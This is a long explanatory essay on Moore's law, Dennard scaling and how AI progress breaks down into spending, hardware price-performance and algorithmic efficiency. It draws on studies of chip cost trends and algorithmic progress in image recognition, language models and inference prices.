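# Moore's law, the newer regularities in machine learning progress, and how better sense-making could be measured

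## What Moore's law measures and how AI progress is broken down

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades it was the standard measure of progress in computing. Some forecasters now think that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) follows other regularities, and that these are replacing Moore's law or that it was only one case of them. Are they right, and could we measure how well a system makes sense of information, rather than how fast it computes?

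A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors, other components and the wires that join them. Manufacturers make chips by a process much like printing, and a chip with a thousand components takes about as long to print as one with ten. Putting more components on each chip therefore makes each component cheaper, as long as not too many chips come out faulty.

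### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that at any given time, some number of components per chip minimizes the cost per component. Adding components to a small chip makes each one cheaper because they share the price of the silicon and the package, but past a certain point defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The cost-minimizing number was about 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years, with the number reaching 65,000 in 1975. He also expected a component in 1970 to cost a tenth of what it did in 1965.

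Moore had very little data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts four real data points in the graph: chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, for 1962 to 1965. A further point, for 1959, represents a single transistor, not an integrated circuit. (The Computer History Museum's *1965* counts five points up to 1964 in the internal paper on which the article was based.) The forecast comes from doubling 64 ten more times, which gives 65,536.

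The yearly doubling held, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into factors. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these account for a factor of 640, leaving about 100 for what he called "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that waste less of the surface on insulation and wiring. Moore judged that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. The other two factors alone give a 640-fold gain in 16 years, or a doubling about every 1.7 years. Moore projected a doubling roughly every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version people usually quote.

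### Four quantities under one name

"Moore's law" has since come to mean at least four different things. The number of transistors per chip is closest to what Moore plotted, although he counted every kind of component, and only at the chip size that made each component cheapest. The cost of a transistor was part of his original argument, and Intel's *Press Kit* still includes it in the definition, saying that the doubling comes "with minimal rise in cost". The name is also used for how fast transistors switch and for how fast a computer runs a program as a result.

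The fourth is computing per dollar. Brooks discusses a chart of it that the investor Steve Jurvetson updated from one by Ray Kurzweil. The chart plots calculations per second per constant dollar, starting with the code-breaking machines of the 1940s, before there were any chips. Its latest points are graphics processors (GPUs), chips built to do many multiplications and additions in parallel. Brooks accepts that the growth is real but calls the change of quantity "a bit of a sleight of hand". He is right that the Moore's law label doesn't fit, but computing per dollar is arguably what matters to someone buying computation. AI forecasters have settled on it too, calling it hardware price-performance, the computing rate that a dollar of chip buys, adjusted for inflation.

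### Dennard scaling

For some thirty years hardly anyone needed to distinguish these quantities, because shrinking a transistor improved all of them together. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) described how to shrink one by a factor κ. The designer divides the voltages and every length, including the vertical ones, by κ, and multiplies the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon underneath by κ. The electric field is voltage over length, so it stays the same, and the small device behaves like the large one at a lower current. Dennard and his colleagues built transistors with κ = 5 and found that their measured curves closely matched those of the originals after rescaling current and voltage by five.

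What this does to heat matters most. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) sets out the arithmetic:

power per unit area = gates per unit area × capacitance per gate × clock rate × voltage²

A gate here is a small switching circuit, and its capacitance is the charge needed to change its voltage by one volt. In a typical generation of chips, κ is about 1.4. Gates per area then rise by κ², or 2, while capacitance falls by a factor of κ, clock speed rises by κ, and the square of the voltage halves. Multiplying these gives the change in power density, κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1. The new chip has twice as many gates, each 1.4 times as fast, but costs about the same and runs no hotter. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, list the benefits as faster, lower-energy and cheaper gates. Real chips followed this pattern only loosely.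 Supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s for system reasons, and power density rose gradually even when scaling was going well.

The recipe failed because voltage could not keep falling as transistors shrank. Dennard and his colleagues had already noticed that leakage would not scale. A transistor that is off still passes a little current, which depends exponentially on the gate voltage, and the steepness of that dependence is the same however small the device. Lowering the switching voltage along with the other dimensions therefore increases leakage sharply. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) describes two limits that chip makers hit: they could hardly reduce the supply below 1 volt, and the insulating layer under the gate leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. If the voltage stays fixed, power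 density rises by κ² each generation, so heat per unit area doubles. If the clock speed also stays fixed, power density rises by a factor of 1.4.

So designers stopped raising clock speeds. The online notes *Dennard scaling* say the scaling broke down around 2006, with the first signs in a 2004 Pentium 4. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) describes a marked slowdown from 2007 and almost no scaling left by 2012. The dates differ because the scaling faded over several years.

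Transistors went on shrinking, helped by a new insulating material in 2007, and from here the four quantities parted:

- The count per chip kept rising, but late. Hennessy and Patterson find that by 2018 it stood about 15-fold below Moore's 1975 line, which is nearly four doublings, or eight years.
- Cost per transistor did worse. Hennessy, in slides for a talk, has it slowing faster than the count because of the price of factories, and Kressel, in *The end of Moore’s Law?*, an essay for the OECD, writes that unit costs have begun to rise for the most advanced chips.
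- Single-processor performance had improved by about 50% a year from 1986 to about 2002. With the clock stuck, makers put several processors on each chip, which helps only as far as a program divides into parallel parts. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, no number of processors will make it more than ten times faster.
- Computing per dollar came to depend on the job. Neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, consist largely of multiplications and additions that can run in parallel, so they suit GPUs. For AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks such figures, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

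Anyone who says that Moore's law has ended, or that it hasn't, therefore has to say which of the four they mean.

### Effective compute

Hardware price-performance is one input to an AI system among several. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual unit of computing work, and the total is its training compute. Forecasters break progress in training down much as Moore broke down his curve:

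effective compute = spending × hardware price-performance × algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed result, through better methods, code or data. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, first built in 2023, defines effective compute as the physical FLOP that a given level of performance would take if algorithms had not improved. In its 2023 figures, which are long out of date as forecasts, the largest training run cost $61 million and a dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP over a chip's working life, which gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ physical FLOP. If a new method then reached the same result with a third of the compute, the same money and chips would deliver about 7 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP.

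The factors multiply because each is measured per unit of the one before it: dollars, FLOP per dollar, and effective FLOP per physical FLOP. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the early image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in the field, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Over the same years, hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law made compute 11 times cheaper, so matching AlexNet became about 480 times cheaper overall.

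Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

doubling time in years = log 2 / log g

For chips at 1.49× a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.399, or 1.7 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) repeats a common estimate for algorithmic progress of about 3× a year, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 1.099 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months.

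| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, Moore's 1965 forecast | 2× | 12 months |
| Components per chip, Moore's 1975 forecast | 1.41× | 2 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Algorithmic progress, common estimate | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

Growth from different sources can be combined by adding doublings per year, but not by adding or multiplying doubling times. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training runs rises 3.5× a year. Multiplying that by 1.49 for better chips gives 5.2×, close to the 5× it reports for training compute, though the check is rough because the two trends cover different years. With another 3× from algorithms, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year and doubles every three months. In doublings per year, spending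 contributes about 1.8, algorithms 1.6 and chips 0.6. Chips contribute the least but could still set the pace, because cheaper chips may be part of what makes the spending and research worthwhile.

The algorithmic factor is also by far the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers pick a level of performance and compare how much compute it took to reach then and now, so the result depends on the level they pick. For image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found a doubling time of about nine months for the same field, and argued that a bar as low as AlexNet's tends to understate progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead took the fall in the price of using models whose weights anyone can download, where sellers have little room for high margins, and divided it by the fall in hardware prices.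 This left about 3× a year, which agrees with the common estimate. However, this figure concerns the cost of running models rather than training them, and it also includes any effects the other terms missed.

Software and hardware gains take effect at different speeds when the formula covers all the chips a company or country owns instead of a single training run. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats better software as raising the output of every installed chip, while better hardware helps only through newly bought chips. A threefold software gain can therefore take effect almost at once, but a threefold hardware gain takes full effect only after the old chips wear out and are replaced.

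Effective compute is still an input. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models performance as a function of money spent, and this function improves as chips and algorithms do. The improvement makes it possible to get an old result for less money or a better result for the same money. Multiplying the factors that make up effective compute does not show how much better that result will be.

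### Regularities, and four views of them

In this debate, a regularity is a trend stable enough to forecast from, whether or not anyone knows its cause. The trend Moore described in 1965 is an example. He based it on a handful of data points and a sense that there was no fundamental obstacle, and it held for ten years. Knowing the cause helps mainly with guessing when a trend will change, which is how Moore was able in 1975 to predict the slowdown.

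A recent example in AI is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the finding that the horizon for software tasks, at a 50% success rate, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It argues that growth in compute plausibly drove this trend. If so, a forecaster who extends the line also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that compute will keep growing as it has.

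There are roughly four views of what drives these trends. Some people think cheaper chips still determine how fast AI improves, because everything else in AI runs on them. Others think better algorithms and data now matter more than chips. A third group looks to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a model's error as a function of compute, data or model size. This group sees chips and algorithms as two ways of moving along the same curve. A fourth group doubts that there is any law and thinks these trends last as long as people keep paying for them. They argue that even Moore's law, which the Computer History Museum calls a self-fulfilling prophecy, was partly a target that the industry worked to meet.

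## The case that cheaper chips still set the pace

On the first view, the price of computation determines what AI researchers can attempt. Transistors no longer shrink on Moore's schedule, but the computing a dollar buys for AI work still grows at roughly the pace of Moore's law. Bigger budgets and better algorithms multiply that amount, so effective computation would grow more slowly if chips stopped improving.

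### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and reward. He writes that over 70 years of research, general methods that use a lot of computation have ended up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. He attributes this ultimately to Moore's law, or more exactly to the exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. Researchers who assume computing power is fixed can improve a system mainly by adding knowledge about the problem, and this works over the length of a typical project. But soon afterwards much more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the hand-crafted one.

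His first case is chess, where the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand the game. Go programs followed some 20 years later, combining search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later went further in the same direction. Computer vision researchers also dropped their hand-designed features.

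Sutton chose these cases himself, and they all come from games and recognition tasks, where success is easy to score. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that compute plus general methods "keeps winning", but asks which kinds of problems this holds for.

Sutton's history suggests that methods able to use more computation win once more computation is available, but doubling budgets would also make more available, even if chip prices stayed the same. Crediting cheaper chips requires showing that computing per dollar is still rising and that this, rather than larger budgets, accounts for the growth in computation.

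### Computing per dollar since 2023

The first of these is fairly well supported. Epoch AI's 2026 study looks at what people actually bought, since the best-value chip on the market may hardly sell. It covers 24 AI chips over the twelve quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, and for each quarter computes

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold)

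with prices in constant 2025 dollars. This is an average over all the dollars spent. In the last quarter of 2025, taking Nvidia's older H100 at its 2025 price as 1, buyers spent $32 billion on the GB300, which scores 2.33, $15.5 billion on the GB200, at 1.76, and $12.6 billion on everything else. The average comes to about 2.3. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9, but it took less than 3% of the money and lifts the average by only 0.1.

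An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters gives the 49% a year mentioned earlier. The 90% interval is 36% to 66%, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Using only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year.

The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's share of spending went from 20% at the end of 2024 to 79% a year later. An individual chip's performance per dollar improves slowly after launch (the H100's went from 0.80 to 1.00 in three years), so the average rises mainly when buyers move to a new generation. The twelve quarters include only one complete move of this kind, and the 90% interval comes from resampling those quarters, so it can't show whether the Blackwell jump was typical. Another flat stretch may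 have followed in 2026, because according to Epoch AI, Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not yet recorded any sales of it by the end of July.

These are also prices, which depend on the market as well as on engineering. Spending in the study's table totals about $196 billion for 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the components of that year's chips from four designers cost roughly $53 billion. The two totals don't cover exactly the same chips, but the gap is wide enough that a change in Nvidia's margin could move the trend even if the chips stayed the same. The study counts Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes them look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer.

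Chip prices also leave out the cost of servers and networks. Epoch AI found that between 2019 and 2025 the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost doubled each year. Performance per dollar for whole systems therefore grew only 25% a year.

### Has the pace changed?

An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 found slower improvement. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) also estimates a slower rate.

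| Estimate | Unit per dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s | 33% | 2.46 years |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit FLOP/s | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Best-value GPU of each month | 32-bit FLOP/s | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Leading AI chips (Rahman) | FLOP/s | 30% | 2.6 years |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | bit-operations per second | 49% | 1.7 years |

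The last row uses a different unit, so it doesn't by itself show an acceleration. The older study counted operations on 32-bit numbers. During the years it covers, chip makers began adding tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of less precise numbers at once, and a 32-bit count misses most of their work. Counting operations at whatever precision a chip runs fastest would instead overstate progress, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed even if the circuits are no better. Epoch's newer measure multiplies peak operations per second by the number of bits in each, which removes the gain from lower precision but keeps the gain from better circuits.

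Suppose an old chip does 10 trillion 32-bit operations a second, and its successor does the same but can also do 80 trillion 16-bit operations a second with special circuits. The gain is zero if we count only 32-bit operations and eightfold if we count operations regardless of precision. Multiplying each chip's operations by their bit width gives 320 trillion and 1,280 trillion bit-operations a second, a fourfold gain. Some of the gap between 2.46 and 1.7 years probably comes from such gains, which the older unit left out.

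The older study also counted each GPU model once, at one price, however many sold. Epoch trusted its 2.5-year figure most, because the faster trend among machine-learning GPUs could mean that laboratories had started buying better chips. The sales-weighted average has the same weakness, since it also rises when buyers switch to better chips. The range for that average, 1.4 to 2.3 years, overlaps the older range for machine-learning GPUs, 1.54 to 3.13 years.

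So the data don't establish that improvement has sped up, but they do count against a marked slowdown. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, an average gain of 49% a year, though these are two hand-picked flagships. Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, had earlier looked at GPU specifications and processor benchmarks and tentatively concluded that progress had slowed, with a tenfold fall in the price of computing taking about twelve years, up from about four. Epoch's older study, which covered a longer period, found a tenfold gain every 8.2 years.

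### Where the gains come from, and which can run out

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists denser transistors, better chip designs and lower precision as the three main sources of recent improvement. Epoch AI found that raw operations per second have risen by only about 20% a year, with tensor cores and lower precision accounting for the rest of the improvement.

The gains from lower precision are nearly exhausted. The usual number formats in AI have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, an eightfold reduction at most, and Epoch sees little or no room to go further. Bit-operations exclude this gain, so losing it won't directly slow the 49% trend, but users will no longer get the extra improvement.

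Specialised circuits have more room to improve, but part of their gain is also a one-off. Moving from a general-purpose design to one built for multiplying blocks of numbers removes waste that a designer can remove only once. Moore thought the "cleverness" term in his own breakdown was limited for much the same reason.

Smaller transistors still save energy and let designers fit more circuits on a chip, but they may no longer lower the price. According to Kressel's OECD essay, unit costs are starting to rise for the most advanced chips. If that is right, shrinking transistors alone no longer makes computation cheaper, and the gains have to come from getting more out of each transistor or from other parts of the chip.

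One of those other parts, high-bandwidth memory, is the most expensive component of an AI chip. It consists of stacks of fast memory that the manufacturer packages together with the processor. A processor can only work on numbers that have reached it, so if memory is too slow, the circuits sit idle and peak performance overstates what a buyer gets. Older figures on the circuit-board vendor ALLPCB's page, which appear to come from an Epoch study, show compute doubling every 2.3 years but memory bandwidth only every 4.1. Over ten years, compute would grow about 20 times and bandwidth about five times.

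More recent evidence suggests that designers have responded. Epoch built an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured this way, grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for plain 8-bit compute. For this kind of work, peak arithmetic has recently understated progress. (The figures describe total capacity, so they don't convert into performance per dollar.)

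Supply is the more immediate problem with memory. Three companies make most of the world's memory, and Epoch considers memory perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. Demand from AI that year also raised memory prices for phones, cars and game consoles. A shortage like this can stall improvements in price-performance for a while, even when the engineering is going well.

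Electricity is the other constraint. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives a doubling time of two years, which fits the title. Epoch's 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent with it. The overview's example, a 2024 chip that does about three times as much computation per watt as one from 2020, implies 32% a year, or a doubling time of 2.5 years. Whichever figure is correct, efficiency has improved at about the same rate as performance per dollar, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as before. A company that triples its chip budget therefore needs about three times the power, and according to Epoch AI a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

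### Chips or money?

Computing per dollar is rising, but it accounts for a modest share of the growth in training compute. Training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.49, and more chips and longer training runs contribute the remaining factor of about 3.4. Measured in doublings, better chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth, and other breakdowns give similar shares.

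Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into physical quantities instead of dollars. Each year the chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training lasted 1.53 times as long. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the policy research institute IAPS, attributes about 40% of this growth to more chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to better chips. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.33 a year for better hardware.

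| What grew | Growth per year | From better chips | Chips' share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 1.49× per dollar | 25% |
| Training compute, leading models, since 2018 | 4.2× | 1.41× per chip | 27% |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | about 4× | about 1.33× per watt | 21% |

Even the 27% overstates the chips' contribution, because it measures speed per chip rather than per dollar. A faster chip usually costs more, so some of that gain comes from extra spending. Longer runs also cost money, since they use the same hardware for more months. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending.

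A defender of the chip view can reply that the frontier is a special case, where a few companies race to outspend each other. Across the whole industry, cheaper compute counts for more. Adding up the quarterly figures in Epoch's price-performance study gives the following:

| All AI chips sold | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.1× | 1.6× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23× | 1.91× |
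| Computing power sold | 3.8× | 3.1× |

In 2025, improvements in computing power per dollar contributed more to the growth in computing power than increased spending did. This is probably the best recent evidence that cheaper chips still set the pace.

The defender can also say that the two factors aren't independent, because cheap computation is what makes the spending worthwhile. At the cost-effectiveness of a P100, the chips sold in 2025 would have cost over $6 trillion, and nobody would have bought them. A breakdown into factors can't settle this, since it would look the same whether low prices drew the money in or the money came for other reasons. (Large orders may also push prices down, through learning in production.)

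The timing is weak evidence that better value did not drive spending. Spending tripled while performance per dollar was almost flat, and slowed when performance per dollar nearly doubled. Two changes are very little to go on, and shortages may have capped purchases in 2025. But the 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when buyers had just seen what the systems could do.

Something similar happened a decade earlier, according to Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI and a co-author of the study that found the 44-fold efficiency gain. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he says the compute used to train AI systems roughly followed Moore's law from the 1960s to 2012. From 2012 to 2018 it grew about tenfold a year for the largest systems, 300,000-fold in all, while six years of Moore's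 law would have brought an eightfold increase. Hernandez credits the break to AlexNet, which convinced people that neural networks would have commercial uses. The extra computing power already existed in data centres and gaming machines, and its owners could switch it to AI faster than universities could train researchers.

Sutton's explanation therefore fits most of the 70 years he wrote about, but not the last few years before his essay. In those years, and again after 2022, spending set the pace. Cheaper chips mattered earlier in the process, because they determined when a demonstration like AlexNet became affordable. AlexNet ran on two GPUs, in roughly what Hernandez calls a souped-up gaming computer, and he thinks its main ingredients had existed for 10 or 20 years before enough compute was available.

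### The next twenty or thirty years

Hernandez knew how fast spending was rising and still considered Moore's law the compute trend that matters most over 20 to 30 years. He used the term to mean computation per dollar. He thought AI chips shifted the long trend upward without changing its slope. He argued that someone in the 1960s who knew the trend would last could have foreseen desktop computers and smartphones by extrapolating to when a machine would become small and cheap enough.

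The arithmetic supports him, because spending can't keep growing like this. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At that pace, an annual rate of $40 billion would reach about $41 trillion in five years, more than the United States economy produces now. Training runs will probably stop getting longer before spending stops growing. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends developers reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers bought chips faster to compensate.

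Once budgets grow only as fast as the economy, chips and algorithms have to supply nearly all further growth, and the rate at which chips improve becomes very important. Over 20 years, an improvement of 49% a year multiplies computing per dollar by about 2,900. The factor is 300 at 33% a year, the rate in Epoch's older study, and 38 at 20%, the rate for raw operations.

It is hard to know which of these to extrapolate. If much of the 49% comes from offsets in Hernandez's sense, such as specialised circuits, the underlying trend may be closer to the lowest figure. According to the abstract of a talk in Argonne National Laboratory's *Microelectronics Colloquium*, the same worry applies to Sutton's lesson, because gains in computing power are becoming more expensive as Moore's law fades. Hernandez's own trend, computation per dollar on ordinary processors, had already slowed after 2000. He pointed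 out that many of the technologies behind Moore's law had stalled before and been replaced by others, so the old pace might return, and the slowdown might look like an aberration a century from now. But he wouldn't say what the new exponent was, or whether there would be one, and thought people who had spent years building chips were best placed to forecast it.

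## The case that better algorithms and data now outpace chips

Hernandez thought cheaper computation would matter most over several decades, but his measurements are the starting point for the opposing view, that better methods and training data now add more to AI each year than better chips do. Nearly all the evidence comes from tracking how much compute or money a fixed result takes over time. A dollar buys roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computation each year, so methods are ahead of chips if the compute needed for the result shrinks by a larger factor than that each year.

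### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

The first well-known measurement of this kind in AI is history by now, but later ones follow its pattern. Hernandez and Brown took AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, as the fixed result. The correct label had to be among a network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. They trained newer networks from public code, noted when each one reached the mark, and multiplied

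training compute = FLOP per image × images per pass × passes through the data

The 44-fold saving came mostly from fewer training passes. EfficientNet, the 2019 record holder, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the FLOP per pass. With cheaper chips as well, the total cost fell 480-fold.

The 16-month doubling time suggests smoother progress than there was. OpenAI, where both researchers worked, lists only six record holders in its summary of the study, including AlexNet. GoogLeNet cut the compute 4.3-fold in September 2014, and the next record came in April 2017. The total saving also depends on small choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its makers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the learning rate, which controls how far a network adjusts at each step, often changed the measured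 efficiency by a factor of two to four.

Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. In translation, a 2017 network matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, so efficiency doubled every six months. In Go, the compute needed fell eightfold in a year, though a single laboratory was refining its own program. For image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarises a later fit to a hundred networks, which gives the nine-month doubling time mentioned earlier.

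The measurement also starts too late to include some of the biggest gains. Nobody had reached AlexNet's accuracy before AlexNet, so the measurement leaves out whatever compute its inventors saved over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown guess that an older game-playing method, simply scaled up, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute to reach AlphaGo's level. A fixed-result measure records catch-up progress, which means using less compute to reach a capability that already exists.

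Software had already improved faster than chips in fields without neural networks. Hernandez and Brown describe commercial programs for mixed-integer optimization, a kind of planning problem, that doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. That made them several hundred thousand times faster, compared with a gain of about 1,500 times from Moore's law. The chief executive of a company that sells such a program designed the benchmark. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms. Only 30% to 43% of them improved faster than hardware on problems with a million items, and many hardly improved at all.

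### Language models, 2012 to 2023

For language models, Ho and colleagues used a different method. They gathered test results for 231 models, mostly from published papers, and fitted a formula to them. Each result was a loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of standard texts such as a collection of Wikipedia articles. The formula starts from a scaling law:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

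Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants. More parameters or more text reduce the loss, but by less and less. Ho and colleagues then let later models get more out of each parameter and each word:

effective N = N × e^(a·t)  and  effective D = D × e^(b·t)

where t is the publication date in years. Suppose two models have the same N and D, but the newer one has the lower loss. The fit credits the difference to a and b. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and

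halving time for the compute needed = ln 2 / (a + b)

If a and b were both 0.55, for instance, the compute needed would shrink threefold a year and halve every 7.6 months.

The preprint's preferred formula gave a halving time of 8.4 months. In the version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, the preferred formula gives 6.1 months. Pooling the many variants they tried gives 7.5 months, or about 3× a year, which is the source of the common estimate. The interval around the pooled figure is wide, from roughly 2 to 22 months, or 64× to 1.5× a year.

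People often quote a narrower range than the published figures justify. The preprint gave an interval of 5 to 14 months, which Epoch AI's web page about the study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, still shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6× a year from "a 2024 study", which is about what the preprint's interval implies.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a saving of about 22,000×. Chips improving at 33% a year, the rate in Epoch's older study, would have given about 13×. On this estimate, algorithms improved far more than chips, but contributed less than chips and spending combined, because the physical compute in training runs grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000 literally, since they never see a saving of even 10,000× in their data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also argues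 that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help more as training runs grow.

The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which then teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through problems and has become much more important since 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by one of the study's co-authors, lists individual post-training techniques that usually improved a model as much as using 5 to 30 times the compute would have.

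The essay's author now guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10× a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says the guess might change from day to day. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about 6× a year, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score for each model. The essay's author also concedes a serious flaw in one of his papers, which treated every laboratory's software as equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

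Some comparisons don't use the formula. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2× to 5× a year, based on how scores rise with compute among OpenAI's older models. This estimate rests on one pair of models and one test, but it makes a rate close to 1× hard to believe.

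### The price of a fixed score

Most users never train a model. They pay for its output by the token, a fragment of a word, and what they notice is the price. *The Price of Progress* tracks how much it costs to run whole benchmarks at a given score. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the benchmarks are GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). Its authors multiplied the tokens each model used by the cheapest price on offer and fitted

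log(cost of the benchmark run) = constant + c₁ × score + c₂ × date

with the score on a log-odds scale. The coefficient on the date shows how fast the cost of a given score falls. They counted cost per run because newer models often charge less per token but write many more tokens before they answer. The main sample contains only models that were a best buy when they appeared, meaning that no earlier model was both cheaper and better.

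| Yearly fall in price (90% interval) | All best buys | Open-weight best buys | Open-weight, after removing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32) | too few models | too few models |

The gap between the first two columns is large for mathematics. The gap is probably there because sellers of closed models have cut their profit margins, while sellers of open-weight (downloadable) models have little margin to cut.

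The last column contains a small error. Rahman's hardware figure is a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3, which makes a computation 23% cheaper, but the paper treats it as a 30% fall in price, a factor of 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 gives an algorithmic share of about 3.5× for both tests. Using the 49% a year that Epoch AI finds for chips sold since 2023 gives 3.1×. Both results are still near 3×, more than twice what chips contributed.

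The choice of sample affects the result much more. When the sample includes every open-weight model, the price of a given GPQA score falls by only 1.2× a year. This is less than the hardware gain alone and leaves 0.85× for algorithms (interval 0.4 to 1.7). For mathematics, the factor left for algorithms is 1.9×. The paper's explanation is that many developers aim for speed or for other skills, so their models look poor on any one test. That is reasonable, but it means the 3× describes the best offers on the market, not models in general.

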